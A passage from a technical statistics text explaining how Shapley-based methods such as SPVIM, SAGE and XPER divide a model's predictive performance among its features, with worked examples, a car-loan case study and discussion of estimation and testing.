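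The problem is worse when one outcome is much more common than the other, because few people then have a risk near one half. *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests* reports a related failure in fitted random forests, which combine many decision trees. Researchers often judge a feature in these models by shuffling its values and counting the additional errors. In simulated and real data, this count became worse at separating relevant from irrelevant features as the classes became more unbalanced, especially in small samples and for weak effects. One reason was that the trees increasingly predicted the more common class. The paper proposes measuring the loss in AUC instead of the increase in errors.

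### Order effects that come from the measure

The markers are independent, and their effects on risk simply add up. Whether they overlap, complement each other or do neither still depends on the measure:

| Measure | A alone | A after B | B alone | B after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0.1295 | 0.1295 | 0.0556 | 0.0556 |
| Deviance | 0.0983 | 0.1094 | 0.0523 | 0.0634 |
| AUC | 0.0925 | 0.0793 | 0.1391 | 0.1259 |
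| Accuracy | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0 |

Under AUC, each marker adds less when it comes second, because one marker is enough to rank some pairs correctly. Under deviance, each adds more when it comes second. Benish shows that the information from two diagnostic tests equals the sum of what each provides alone, minus an interaction term that can be positive, negative or zero. For independent features the term can't be positive, so the two together provide at least as much information as the sum of what each provides alone. The surplus is the information that the features provide about each other once the outcome is known. In the invented population, no healthy person carries both markers, so if we know that a healthy person carries A, we also know that they don't carry B. The surplus in this population is 0.009 bits, or 0.011 on the deviance scale.

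The effect under AUC can be much larger. Suppose that, among both the ill and the healthy, two features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The ill have a higher mean, by 2 on the first feature and by 1 on the second. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) simulates the same kind of population, with normal predictors whose means depend on the outcome, to study how researchers test new markers.

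The best ranking uses the score 2x₁ + x₂, which weights each feature by its difference in means. The score's own mean differs between the groups by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and its variance within each group is 4 + 1 = 5. If one person is drawn from each group, the difference between their scores has mean 5 and variance 10, so the ill person scores higher with probability Φ(5/√10), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In general,

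$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad D^2 = \text{the sum of the squared differences in means}.$$

This gives the following values:

| Features available | D² | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weaker | 1 | 0.760 |
| Stronger | 4 | 0.921 |
| Both | 5 | 0.943 |

The weaker feature raises the AUC by 0.260 if it is added first but by only 0.022 if it is added second. It raises D² by exactly 1 in either order. The Shapley rule gives the stronger feature 68% of the gain in AUC and 80% of D², and the weaker feature gets the rest.

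When features are independent within each group, each one shifts the log-odds of illness by its own amount, whatever the values of the others. D² is the difference between the average log-odds of the ill and those of the healthy, so each feature's contribution to it is also separate. The weaker feature therefore adds the same amount to D² whether or not the stronger one is known, but it adds less to AUC once most pairs are already in the right order. For example, adding the weaker feature to a set with a D² of 9 would raise AUC by only 0.004.

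Medical researchers meet this effect regularly. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* calls it a paradox that a statistically significant marker may barely raise the AUC, especially when the existing model's AUC is already high. Wu and Lee mention a genetic score for type 2 diabetes, built from 18 gene variants, that raised the AUC from 0.900 to 0.901. Such a result doesn't show whether the marker is weak or the other features have left little room for improvement. A Shapley share partly avoids this problem by averaging over early and late positions, but it mixes the two explanations in a single number. The weaker feature's share of 0.141, for example, is the average of 0.260 and 0.022 and is far from both.

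### How prevalence changes the ranking

The specialist clinic described earlier, where half the patients are ill, shows how prevalence can change the ranking. Patients there have a risk of 0.27 with neither marker, 0.58 with only B, 0.93 with only A, and 1.0 with both. Recalculating all the subset values gives these divisions:

| Measure | General population, 23.5% ill: A / B | Clinic, 50% ill: A / B |
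|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 70% / 30% | 55% / 45% |
| Deviance | 64% / 36% | 59% / 41% |
| AUC | 39% / 61% | 39% / 61% |
| Accuracy | 100% / 0% | 37% / 63% |

AUC and its division between the two markers are the same in both populations, but the division of accuracy changes. Carrying B alone now raises a patient's risk from 0.27 to 0.58, which crosses the cut-off. B contributed nothing to accuracy in the general population, but here it contributes more than the other marker.

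R-squared changes because the difference in risk between carriers and non-carriers changes. In the general population, carriers of marker A have a risk of 0.9 and non-carriers a risk of 0.2. In the clinic these risks are 0.97 and 0.45, so the difference falls from 0.7 to 0.52. Marker B's risk difference rises from 0.2 to 0.28. If three quarters of the patients were ill, B would overtake A and receive 54% of the R-squared.

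The total R-squared doesn't show this, because with both markers it is 0.185 in both the general population and the clinic. Only the end points of the scaled Brier score are independent of prevalence, although Wu and Lee describe the score itself that way. Dividing by the variance of the outcome ensures that a useless model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1 in every population, but scores in between can still change. For example, the R-squared for marker A alone is 0.129 in the general population and 0.096 in the clinic.

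Mutual information also depends on the probability of disease before testing, as Benish points out. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* compared six models and found that many measures varied with prevalence, while AUC stayed mostly flat, apart from small fluctuations when prevalence was extremely low.

AUC does change if the features are distributed differently among the ill or the healthy. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* compares hypothetical populations in which two predictors have the same means and spreads but different correlations. Lowering the correlation among both the ill and the healthy from 0.2 to −0.1 raised AUC from 0.770 to 0.795.

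### Changing the scale until contributions add up

In the example with normal features, a curved transformation of the scale removes the order effects completely. Replacing each AUC with 2[Φ⁻¹(AUC)]² turns it into D², and the contributions add up. The right transformation was known there because the distributions were known. In *Beyond Additivity*, Jialai She proposes to learn one from the subset values themselves. The method, *sparse isotonic Shapley regression*, looks for an increasing function T and a score γⱼ for each feature that minimize

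$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Big(T\big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)\big)-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\Big)^2,$$

where w(S) are the Shapley weights from the additive approximation described earlier. T(0) must be 0, and the squares of the scores must add up to 1, which rules out the trivial solution of setting everything to zero. The user can also limit how many features receive a nonzero score.

The calculation alternates between two steps. The first step holds the scores fixed and finds the best increasing function by *isotonic regression*, which averages neighbouring values that would otherwise be in the wrong order. The second holds the function fixed, adjusts the scores to improve the fit, keeps only the largest ones and rescales them.

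In simulations with ten features, the method closely recovered six different transformations, including a square root, a logarithm and an exponential. In another test with three relevant features, the method found all three when there was little noise, but only 62% of them on average with 25 features and the most noise.

She argues that ordinary Shapley values implicitly assume additive contributions, and that measures like R-squared often violate this. The Shapley rule does not make that assumption, since its additivity axiom is about adding value functions, not features. The problem is the additive approximation, which can describe individual subsets poorly.

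She also reports that irrelevant features alone can distort the R-squared scale, even when all the features are independent. This can't be true of the population R-squared of a linear model, where independent features contribute additively and irrelevant ones contribute nothing, so the distortion must come from the finite samples or the fitting procedure.

A study of prostate cancer used eight clinical features to predict the logarithm of tumour volume. Ordinary Shapley values ranked invasion of the seminal vesicles third, with more than 10% of the total, while the new method gave it almost nothing. She considers the second result correct, partly because standard selection procedures drop the feature and its p-value in the full model is 0.6. But those checks measure what the feature adds to all the others. As with the urine test, a feature that adds nothing when it is included last can still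 have a positive Shapley share, so the checks don't show that the share is wrong.

Three further experiments, on house prices, bank credit and diabetes, each compared two performance scales. For house prices, the scales were the negative mean squared error and an exponential function of it. Ordinary Shapley values changed a lot between the two, and some became negative, but the new scores stayed nearly the same. This stability is largely built in, because T can be any increasing function and so only the order of the subset values affects the best fit. In each experiment, both scales put the subsets in the same order.

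The same freedom means the method needs many features to determine the scores. With two markers, the gains in AUC are 0.0925 for A, 0.1391 for B and 0.2183 for both. An increasing function can map these to 1, 2 and 3, or to 1, 100 and 101. Both mappings fit perfectly, but B's score is twice A's under the first and a hundred times A's under the second. A perfectly fitting score, converted back to the original units, equals the feature's gain when used alone, so the converted scores generally don't add up to the total either.

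The method also cannot reconcile R-squared with AUC. A alone has a higher R-squared than B alone but a lower AUC. An increasing function preserves order, so no such function can convert the subsets' values on one measure into their values on the other.

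## What stands in for a missing feature: new models, averaged predictions or averaged scores

So far, each subset value has been the score of the best possible function of the available features. An analyst can write that function down for an invented population, but a bank or a hospital usually has one fitted model, which needs a value for every feature to make a prediction. To measure performance without some features, the analyst must either build a new model or substitute something for the missing values. That choice changes the subset values and the baseline, and it can turn a feature's share from positive to negative.

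### Three ways to score a subset

Suppose a patient carries marker B and nobody has tested for marker A. An analyst could score a prediction for this patient in three ways:

- Build a new model that uses only B. The best one predicts a risk of 0.335 for every carrier of B.
- Keep the model that uses both markers and average its *predictions*. It predicts 1.0 if the patient carries A and 0.3 otherwise. Since 5% of people carry A, the average is 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.95 × 0.3, which is again 0.335.
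- Keep the same model and average its *scores*. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the squared error is 1 for the prediction of 1.0 and 0.09 for the prediction of 0.3, and the weighted average is 0.136.

The first two give a squared error of 0.335², or 0.112. The third gives a larger error because it scores the prediction for each possible value of A separately, then averages the scores. Under squared error, the increase is the variance of those predictions, here 0.023.

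Williamson and Feng's SPVIM builds a new model for each subset. Covert and colleagues write the same idea in terms of a loss ℓ, which is a penalty for each prediction:

$$v(S) = \min_{c} E[\ell(c, Y)] - \min_{g} E[\ell(g(X_S), Y)].$$

The first term is the loss of the best constant prediction c, and the second is the loss of the best function g of the features in S. The formula contains no fitted model, so it measures population importance.

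SAGE, their own method, averages predictions. It defines a restricted version of the fitted model f and compares its loss with that of the model's mean prediction:

$$f_S(x_S) = E[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_f(S) = E[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)] - E[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)].$$

XPER, short for "explainable performance", averages scores. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* defines the value of a subset as

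$$v(S) = E_{Y,X_S}\,E_{X'_{\bar S}}\Big[G\big(Y,\, f(X_S, X'_{\bar S})\big)\Big].$$

Here S̄ is the set of missing features, X′ is a random draw of their values from the population, and G is what one case contributes to the score. For R-squared, G is 1 − (Y − f)²/Var(Y). SAGE and XPER both measure model importance, because the model f stays the same throughout.

Casalicchio and colleagues had already averaged scores this way in 2019, in a method called SFIMP (Shapley Feature IMPortance). Hué, Hurlin and colleagues write in *Appendices to “Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance”* that they know of no other method that does so. They add that SFIMP divides only loss functions and only for a dataset as a whole. XPER also handles measures such as AUC and can divide a single person's contribution to the score among the features.

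For the invented population, with the true risk as the model, the results are:

| | R-squared, new models or averaged predictions | R-squared, averaged scores | AUC, new models or averaged predictions | AUC, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 0 | −0.1851 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.1295 | 0.0738 | 0.5925 | 0.5925 |
| B | 0.0556 | −0.0738 | 0.6391 | 0.6259 |
| A and B | 0.1851 | 0.1851 | 0.7183 | 0.7183 |
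| Share of A | 0.1295 | 0.2589 | 0.0859 | 0.0925 |
| Share of B | 0.0556 | 0.1113 | 0.1325 | 0.1259 |

When scores are averaged for AUC, both people in each pair get a random value for the missing marker. A random value for A can give a healthy person a higher predicted risk than an ill carrier of B, so the AUC for B falls from 0.6391 to 0.6259. A random value for B doesn't lower the AUC for A, because B's effect on risk is too small to reverse a ranking based on A. Each marker now adds the same amount whether it is added first or second, and A's share of the gain rises from 39% to 42%.

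For R-squared, the percentages don't change, but the shares double, and B alone has a negative score even though knowing B helps to predict the disease. The score is negative because the model combines B with a random value of A, using that value as if it were the real one.

### When averaged predictions match new models

The first two approaches agree in the table because the model gives the true risk. If A is unknown, averaging the true risk over A gives the true risk for people with a given value of B, which is the best prediction from B alone. Covert and colleagues prove that SAGE's values equal the population values for squared error when the model is the conditional mean, and for average surprisal when the model gives the true probabilities. The same holds for any *strictly proper scoring rule*, a way of scoring probabilities under which only the true probabilities achieve the best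 expected score.

SAGE can differ from the population version even when the model is optimal. Under absolute error, the best prediction for a yes-or-no outcome is whichever answer is more likely, so the best function in the invented population predicts 1 for carriers of A and 0 for everyone else. SAGE uses this function's mean prediction, 0.05, as its baseline, which is worse than the population version's baseline, the best constant prediction of 0. SAGE therefore divides an improvement of 0.0665 instead of 0.040.

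The two also differ when the model is poor. Halving every predicted risk, as in the earlier example, lowers the model's R-squared to 0.062. SAGE compares this with the R-squared from using the model's mean prediction for everyone, which is −0.077 because that mean is half the prevalence. It then divides the difference of 0.139 between the features, giving 0.097 to A and 0.042 to B. These shares correctly describe the badly calibrated model, but the population shares are still 0.129 and 0.056.

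How well one fitted model can stand in for many new ones varies by dataset. Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of features for each of five datasets and compared each model's performance with the total SAGE value of its features. The correlation was 0.99 for a bank's marketing data and 0.98 for demand for shared bicycles, but only 0.49 for images of handwritten digits. These results support using one model when there are few features. They are weaker evidence for SAGE in particular, because shuffling one feature at a time did almost as well on all five datasets.

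Sometimes an analyst wants to find where a feature's importance to the model differs from its population importance. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in the marketing data, that feature's SAGE value dropped sharply, which pointed to the source of the model's errors. Hué and colleagues simulated two reasons why a model might do worse on new data. When the decision trees were too deep, AUC fell but the percentage going to each feature stayed about the same. When they instead raised the variance of one feature in the new data, AUC fell and that feature's percentage rose.

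### Conditional and marginal averaging

SAGE's definition fills in a missing feature with the values it takes among people who share the known features. This is *conditional averaging*. *Marginal averaging* uses its values in the whole population and ignores what is known about the person:

$$\text{conditional: } E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S], \qquad \text{marginal: } E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Conditional and marginal averaging are identical in the invented population because the markers are independent. They differ for the blood and urine tests discussed earlier if the model uses only the blood test. Conditional averaging gives the same shares as before, 0.82 for the blood test and 0.18 for the urine test. Marginal averaging gives shares of 1 and 0, because the model, given only the urine result, predicts the same value for everyone.

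Marginal averaging gives no credit to a feature the model doesn't use, so the result depends on how the model was written. The two laboratories' tests for marker A are identical, so a model that uses the first result and a model that uses the second make the same prediction for every real patient. Marginal averaging gives all the credit for A to whichever test the model uses, while conditional averaging splits it equally. To score the other test on its own, marginal averaging also uses predictions for patients who are positive in one laboratory and negative in the other, and no such patients exist.

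Covert and colleagues prefer conditional averaging because it keeps the restricted model as close as possible to the full one on average and never needs a prediction for an impossible combination of feature values. It is also the only convention under which an optimal full model gives an optimal restricted model. But their own software uses marginal averaging, because the conditional distribution of the missing features is hard to estimate. They acknowledge that this shifts the results away from the information in each feature and toward the model's mechanism.

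*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package that offers both versions of SAGE. For the conditional version, users can assume the features have a joint normal distribution, which is fast but works only for continuous features. Methods based on decision trees can handle a mixture of feature types, though the most flexible of them takes more computation. Conditional averaging therefore needs a second model to describe how the features relate to one another, and errors in that model will affect the shares.

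XPER uses marginal averaging. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* rejects a conditional alternative on the grounds that it would violate the Shapley axioms. The alternative it describes draws the missing features given both the available features and the outcome. That wouldn't work, because every subset would then have the full model's score, leaving nothing to divide. Conditioning on the available features alone avoids this problem and still satisfies the axioms, because the Shapley formula satisfies them for any list of subset values. This version does give up a stricter property, that a feature the model ignores receives nothing.

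### XPER's benchmark

When no features are available, XPER compares each person's outcome with the model's prediction for a randomly chosen person. The baseline, called the benchmark, is therefore the score the model would get if the outcome were independent of all the features. The benchmark for AUC is 0.5, because a model can't rank people better than chance under those conditions.

*Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* illustrates this with a simulation of three independent, normally distributed features. The first two have the same effect on a yes-or-no outcome, and the third has none. In one run, the researchers fitted a probit model, a type of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to 700 cases and tested it on another 300. The AUC divides as follows:

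$$0.7775 = 0.4984 + 0.1716 + 0.1098 - 0.0023.$$

The first number on the right is the benchmark, which differs slightly from 0.5 because the sample is finite. The third feature is useless, but the fitted model gave it a coefficient of 0.07 by chance, and its share is slightly negative. The first feature receives 61% of the gain, although its coefficient is the same as the second's and its variance is only 20% larger. With 300 test cases, part of the difference between their shares is probably chance too.

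R-squared has a less familiar benchmark. If the predictions are independent of the outcome, their variance adds to the error instead of reducing it. The benchmark is then

$$\phi_0 = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f(X)) + \big(E[Y]-E[f(X)]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

For a well-fitted linear regression, the average prediction equals the average outcome, and the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the outcome is about R-squared, so the benchmark is about minus R-squared. For a badly calibrated model, the benchmark can be quite different from minus R-squared. The model with halved risks, for example, has an R-squared of 0.062 and a benchmark of −0.123.

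Hué and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, with independent features of variance 1. They fitted a linear regression to 3,000 simulated cases and tested it on 1,000 others, with this result:

$$0.5544 = -0.4761 + 0.0948 + 0.9357.$$

They then replaced both features with unrelated random numbers. The original regression had an R-squared of −0.4538, close to the benchmark, while a new regression fitted to the random numbers had an R-squared of −0.0030. The original regression scored so low because its slopes still raised and lowered its predictions in response to numbers that carried no information about the outcome. They attribute the negative score to the constant term, which they did not re-estimate, but the constant was −0.05 and made almost no difference.

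In this example, the share of x₂ is larger than the whole R-squared because the shares add up to the full rise from the benchmark of −0.4761 to 0.5544, not just the part above zero. Without the benchmark beside it, readers can easily take a raw XPER share of R-squared to be roughly twice its actual size. The XPER paper usually reports percentages of the total gain, here 9% and 91%, which avoids this confusion.

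Hué and colleagues consider the benchmark one of XPER's main advantages over SAGE, which starts from a model that predicts the same value for everyone. For AUC, both methods start from 0.5. For R-squared, SAGE's starting point seems easier to interpret, because someone without any features would actually use a constant prediction. XPER starts from a model run on features that have lost all connection with the outcome, which nobody would do knowingly.

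Other measures show the same difference. For accuracy in the invented population, XPER's benchmark is 0.7385 instead of the usual baseline of 0.765, because XPER assigns 5% of people a prediction of illness at random. The gain to divide is therefore 0.0665 instead of 0.040, and all of it goes to A. Deviance has no finite benchmark, because the model predicts a risk of exactly 1.0 for people with both markers, and giving that prediction to a random healthy person produces an infinite surprisal.

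### The car-loan study

*Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* applies XPER to 7,440 car loans from an international bank. For confidentiality, the researchers removed borrowers at random until 20% of those remaining had defaulted. They used 70% of the loans to train an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones. The model predicted default from ten features of the loan and the borrower. Its AUC was 0.8969 on the training data and 0.7521 on the remaining loans. The gain to divide among the features was therefore 0.2521, the amount by which the second figure exceeds the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

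The funding amount (the size of the loan) accounts for about 40% of this gain, or 0.10 in AUC, and the borrower's time in the same job for another 18%. Five other features contribute 8% to 10% each, and the down payment contributes almost nothing.

For the same model, averaging the absolute SHAP values gives the funding amount 28% instead of 40%, and gives the price of the car more than twice its XPER percentage. SHAP measures how far a feature moves the predictions, whether or not it moves them in the right direction. Absolute values also can't be negative, so they can't reveal a feature that makes the predictions worse.

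*Permutation importance* measures how much AUC falls when one feature's values are shuffled among the borrowers. It gives the price of the car about twice the percentage that XPER does. Hué and colleagues show that this fall in AUC is one of the terms in a feature's XPER value, with a weight of one over the number of features. Permutation importance is therefore XPER's counterpart to leave-one-out importance. With ten features, it has a tenth of the weight in XPER, and the rest goes to comparisons in which the model also lacks some of the other features.

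XPER's ranking differs most from that of XGBoost's built-in importance, which averages the improvement a feature brings each time a tree uses it. A recent credit problem ranks first on that measure but ninth under XPER. Only 2.2% of the borrowers had one, so, like marker A, it may be very informative about those few but leave most pairs of borrowers tied, which would keep its contribution to AUC small.

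The published appendices extend the analysis to seven measures. The funding amount and job tenure together account for at least 56% of the gain under each measure, but the ranking of the other features varies. The price of the car ranks third for AUC, fourth for precision, and last or second-to-last for the rest. It has a negative share of sensitivity, the proportion of defaulters that the model correctly identifies. Accuracy, balanced accuracy, sensitivity and specificity give identical percentages because, for each of them, the gain over the benchmark is the covariance between the outcome and the yes-or-no prediction, multiplied by a constant that cancels when the shares are converted to percentages.

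Marginal averaging makes these figures harder to trust. A typical loan in the data was about €11,500, for a car worth about €13,000, so the two amounts are probably closely related. But XPER combines one borrower's loan with another borrower's car. Some of the resulting loans would be several times the price of the car, and the model was trained on few or no such cases. An unknown part of the 40% may therefore come from predictions for loans the bank would never make.

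The study also uses XPER to improve the model. The researchers split the training borrowers into two groups by the similarity of their individual XPER values and fitted a separate model to each group. The AUC on the test data rose from 0.752 to 0.912, whereas grouping borrowers by their features gave only 0.744. The 0.912 figure needs caution, because a borrower's XPER values depend on whether that borrower defaulted. If test borrowers were grouped by these values, their group would already contain information about whether they defaulted. It would be a strong clue, since default rates in the two training groups were 13% and 52%. A bank can't calculate XPER values for a new applicant, because it doesn't yet know whether the applicant will default.

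### Does refitting distort the shares?

The XPER paper presents the method's use of a single model as an advantage. It argues that refitting a linear regression without some of its features causes *omitted-variable bias*, in which the coefficient of a remaining feature picks up part of the effect of a correlated feature that was removed. According to the paper, this bias "necessarily distorts the Shapley value". The criticism applies to methods such as LMG, which fit a new regression for every subset of features.

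The outcome x₁ − 0.3x₂ from the earlier discussion of R-squared shows what happens. Both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the variance of the outcome is 0.73. An analyst who has only one feature can refit the regression or keep the old coefficient and replace the missing feature with its average:

| Available feature | Refitted coefficient | Mean squared error | Old coefficient | Mean squared error |
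|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.82 | 0.058 | 1 | 0.090 |
| x₂ | 0.30 | 0.640 | −0.30 | 1.000 |

The refitted coefficients are biased estimates of each feature's effect when the other is held fixed, and the coefficient of x₂ has the wrong sign. But the refitted coefficients give better predictions than the old ones, because a prediction from x₂ alone should use all the information x₂ provides about x₁. Using x₂ alone with its old coefficient gives worse predictions than using no features.

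Population importance measures how well a subset of features can predict the outcome, so the best predictor from that subset is the target. Correcting that predictor's "bias" would move the estimate away from the target. Refitting the model gives the LMG shares found earlier, 0.656 and 0.074. Keeping the old coefficients and averaging the predictions gives 0.82 and −0.09. XPER's percentages, 112% and −12%, are in the same proportions as these averaged-prediction shares.

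These are the figures from Hoffman's method, which Grömping rejected. XPER and Hoffman's method give the same percentages for any linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* shows that a feature's XPER share of R-squared is twice its coefficient times its covariance with the outcome, divided by the outcome's variance. Converted to percentages, these shares are the same as Hoffman's. The paper also states that the shares are positive if the training and test data come from the same population, except when a feature's true coefficient is zero. This is wrong when features are correlated, and x₂ is a counterexample.

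A better argument against refitting is that the new model may be the wrong kind. Suppose the outcome equals x₂, which is the square of a normally distributed x₁ plus noise. A linear regression on both features is exactly right, but one on x₁ alone explains nothing, because the outcome is equally high for large positive and large negative values of x₁. If the noise has the same variance as the square, the best function of x₁ explains half the variance in the outcome, so refitting a straight line would give x₁ too little credit. A more flexible model would solve the problem, but going back to the full regression would not, because its coefficient for x₁ is zero.

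Besides model importance and population importance, Burk and colleagues define *learner importance*, which is how much models from a given learning algorithm rely on a feature when trained on samples of a given size. Refitting the same simple regression for every subset of features measures learner importance. To approximate population importance, they recommend a strong learner that searches over many types of models or combines them, which takes much more computation.

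The objection to refitting is strongest when the question concerns one particular model. A banking supervisor who wants to know why a lender's model works learns little from models the lender has never used. But if the lender is deciding whether to stop asking applicants about their jobs, the relevant performance is that of a new model trained without that feature.

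## Estimating the shares from data, with confidence intervals and tests

Researchers have to estimate a population's subset values from a sample, which makes the shares uncertain. Williamson and Feng estimate SPVIM by training new models for a random selection of subsets. Their confidence intervals account for the limited numbers of both people and subsets sampled.

### The algorithm

For n people and p features, the algorithm has four steps:

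1. Draw γn subsets at random, where γ is a number that the researcher chooses, such as 1 or 2. The chance of drawing a particular subset S is proportional to one divided by the binomial coefficient "p − 2 choose |S| − 1", the weight from the least-squares form of the Shapley value. The empty and full sets have a weight of 1.
2. Train a model for each different subset drawn, and for the empty and full sets. A subset that comes up several times needs only one model.
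3. Score each model on people whose data did not help to train it.
4. Find the shares that best fit the scores by solving a constrained least-squares problem.

Writing S₁, …, Sₘ for the m = γn draws and v̂ for an estimated subset value, the last step is

$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\hat v(\varnothing)+\sum_{j\in S_i}\phi_j-\hat v(S_i)\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j\in N}\phi_j=\hat v(N)-\hat v(\varnothing).$$

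The formula contains no Shapley weights because subsets with larger weights are drawn more often. Computing the solution requires only inverting a matrix, provided that the draws include at least p + 1 different subsets.

Step 3 usually relies on *cross-fitting*. The researcher divides the people into, say, five folds, trains a model on four of them and scores it on the fifth. The researcher repeats this until each fold has been used once for scoring, then averages the five scores. If a flexible model were scored on its own training data, it could score well just by memorizing them.

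The estimated shares always add up to the estimated improvement over the baseline. An estimated share can be negative even though the true one can't, because a useless feature can make a fitted model worse. Williamson and Feng report that negative estimates were close to zero in practice and had confidence intervals that included zero.

The function sp_vim in the R package vimp carries out all four steps. According to R Documentation's *Shapley Population Variable Importance Measure (SPVIM) Estimates and Inference*, its defaults are R-squared, five folds and γ = 1, so a user who wants to divide AUC must specify it. The function also raises negative estimates to zero unless the user turns this off. Burk and colleagues note that vimp normally combines several learning algorithms to approximate the oracle, but if a user chooses a single algorithm, the result describes that learner.

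### How many people and how many subsets

Williamson and Feng prove that, in large samples, an estimated share has approximately a normal distribution around the true share, with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_j)\approx\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{people}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{subsets}}}{\gamma}\right).$$

The first term is the error from observing only n people, and it would remain even if the researcher trained a model for every subset. The second is the error from drawing only γn subsets. Both shrink at the same rate if the number of draws is proportional to the number of people, so increasing the draws faster than that gains little. Suppose the two terms are equal when γ is 1. Doubling the number of draws then narrows the confidence interval by 13%, and using every subset narrows it by 29%. If the number of draws grew more slowly than the number of people, the second error would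 eventually dominate.

The second term also depends on how well the additive approximation fits the subset values. If it fitted perfectly, any sufficiently varied selection of subsets would give the right shares. In the invented population, 1,000 draws would add a standard error of only 0.0003 to marker A's share of AUC, compared with 0.013 from observing 1,000 people. (With two markers, of course, there is no reason to sample subsets at all.)

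The variance formula gives the typical precision for different numbers of people. These 95% intervals for the shares of AUC are centred on the true values:

| People | Share of A (true value 0.086) | Share of B (true value 0.132) | B minus A (true value 0.047) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.030 to 0.142 | 0.063 to 0.202 | −0.054 to 0.148 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 to 0.111 | 0.102 to 0.163 | 0.001 to 0.092 |
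| 4,000 | 0.073 to 0.098 | 0.117 to 0.148 | 0.024 to 0.069 |

A sample of 200 people is too small to tell which marker has the larger share. With 1,000, the typical interval for the difference barely excludes zero. In the same 1,000 people, A's share of R-squared would typically exceed B's by 0.074, with an interval from 0.017 to 0.130. Two opposite rankings can therefore both be statistically significant in the same data, and collecting more data would strengthen the evidence for both.

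### Why imperfect models do little harm

The standard errors above assume that the models' errors don't matter much. Williamson and colleagues explain why this is often reasonable, even though flexible models' predictions improve slowly with more data and are usually much less precise than a simple average. The oracle has the highest possible score, and near a maximum a small change in the prediction function barely changes the score.

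For R-squared, the loss from using a function f instead of the oracle f₀ is exactly

$$R^2(f_0)-R^2(f)=\frac{E\big[(f(X)-f_0(X))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

In the invented population, getting every risk wrong by 0.1 would lower R-squared by 0.056. Getting every risk wrong by 0.01 would lower it by only 0.0006, because the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so the loss from the models' errors becomes negligible by comparison if their typical error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), that is, if it more than halves each time the sample grows sixteenfold. Many learning methods can achieve this rate, at least when there are not too many features or the true function is fairly simple.

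AUC needs a further condition because it depends on order. Putting two people in the wrong order costs an amount proportional to the difference between their risks. If every fitted risk is within ε of the truth, only pairs whose risks differ by 2ε or less can end up in the wrong order, so each mistake is cheap. The total loss is proportional to ε² if such close pairs are also rare. Williamson and colleagues therefore require that

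$$P\{|r(X_1)-r(X_2)|\le t\}\le \kappa t$$

for some constant κ and all small t, where r is the risk and X₁ and X₂ belong to two people drawn at random from the population. The condition on the models is also stricter than for R-squared, because for AUC it is the largest error anywhere that must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), not just the typical one.

Strictly speaking, the invented population fails this test because 45% of random pairs have exactly the same risk. But these ties do no harm when they earn half credit, because ranking two people with the same risk either way makes no difference on average. Different groups have risks at least 0.2 apart, so once every estimated risk is within 0.1 of the truth, the groups are in the right order and no AUC is lost. The main problem for AUC arises when many people have risks that are almost but not exactly equal.

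Cross-fitting removes one more condition, a limit on how complicated the models may be. The other conditions must hold for every subset of features, including subsets that nobody would use for prediction. A learner that works well with all the features but poorly with only two or three can therefore distort the shares.

### Testing whether a feature matters at all

The usual way to test whether a share is zero is to divide the estimate by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. This test fails when the feature is useless, because the best predictions with and without the feature are identical and the ordinary sampling error in the two scores cancels out. The remaining error comes from small differences between the fitted models and generally doesn't follow a normal distribution. Williamson and colleagues warn that a standard test may reject too often or hardly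 ever, depending on how quickly the estimate and its standard error shrink as the sample grows.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a new marker improves an existing model. Many use DeLong's test, which divides the difference between two AUCs by its estimated standard error (*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*). Demler and colleagues showed that the test is invalid when one model has all the features of the other plus some new ones. If the new features are useless, the test rejects the null hypothesis far less often than its nominal rate, and it has correspondingly low power to detect a real improvement (summarized in *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma*).

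*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* defends DeLong's test for its intended use, which is to compare two already fixed models on an independent sample of patients. Fitting a model usually gives even a useless marker a small coefficient by chance, so the two fixed models make different predictions and the difference in AUC has ordinary sampling error. However, because the test compares two particular models, it measures model importance, while the researcher usually wants to know whether the marker itself carries any new information.

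*inference for the difference in the area under the roc curve* (2017) credits Pepe and colleagues with proving that, in an ordinary regression, a marker has no association with the outcome, given the established risk factors, exactly when the AUCs with and without it are equal. Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend testing the marker only once, within the regression, for example with a likelihood-ratio test. Also requiring a significant difference in AUC only reduces power. The endometrial study tested its six indices from routine blood counts this way. None was significant, so it reported the intervals for the change in AUC only as a guide to how large an improvement it might have missed.

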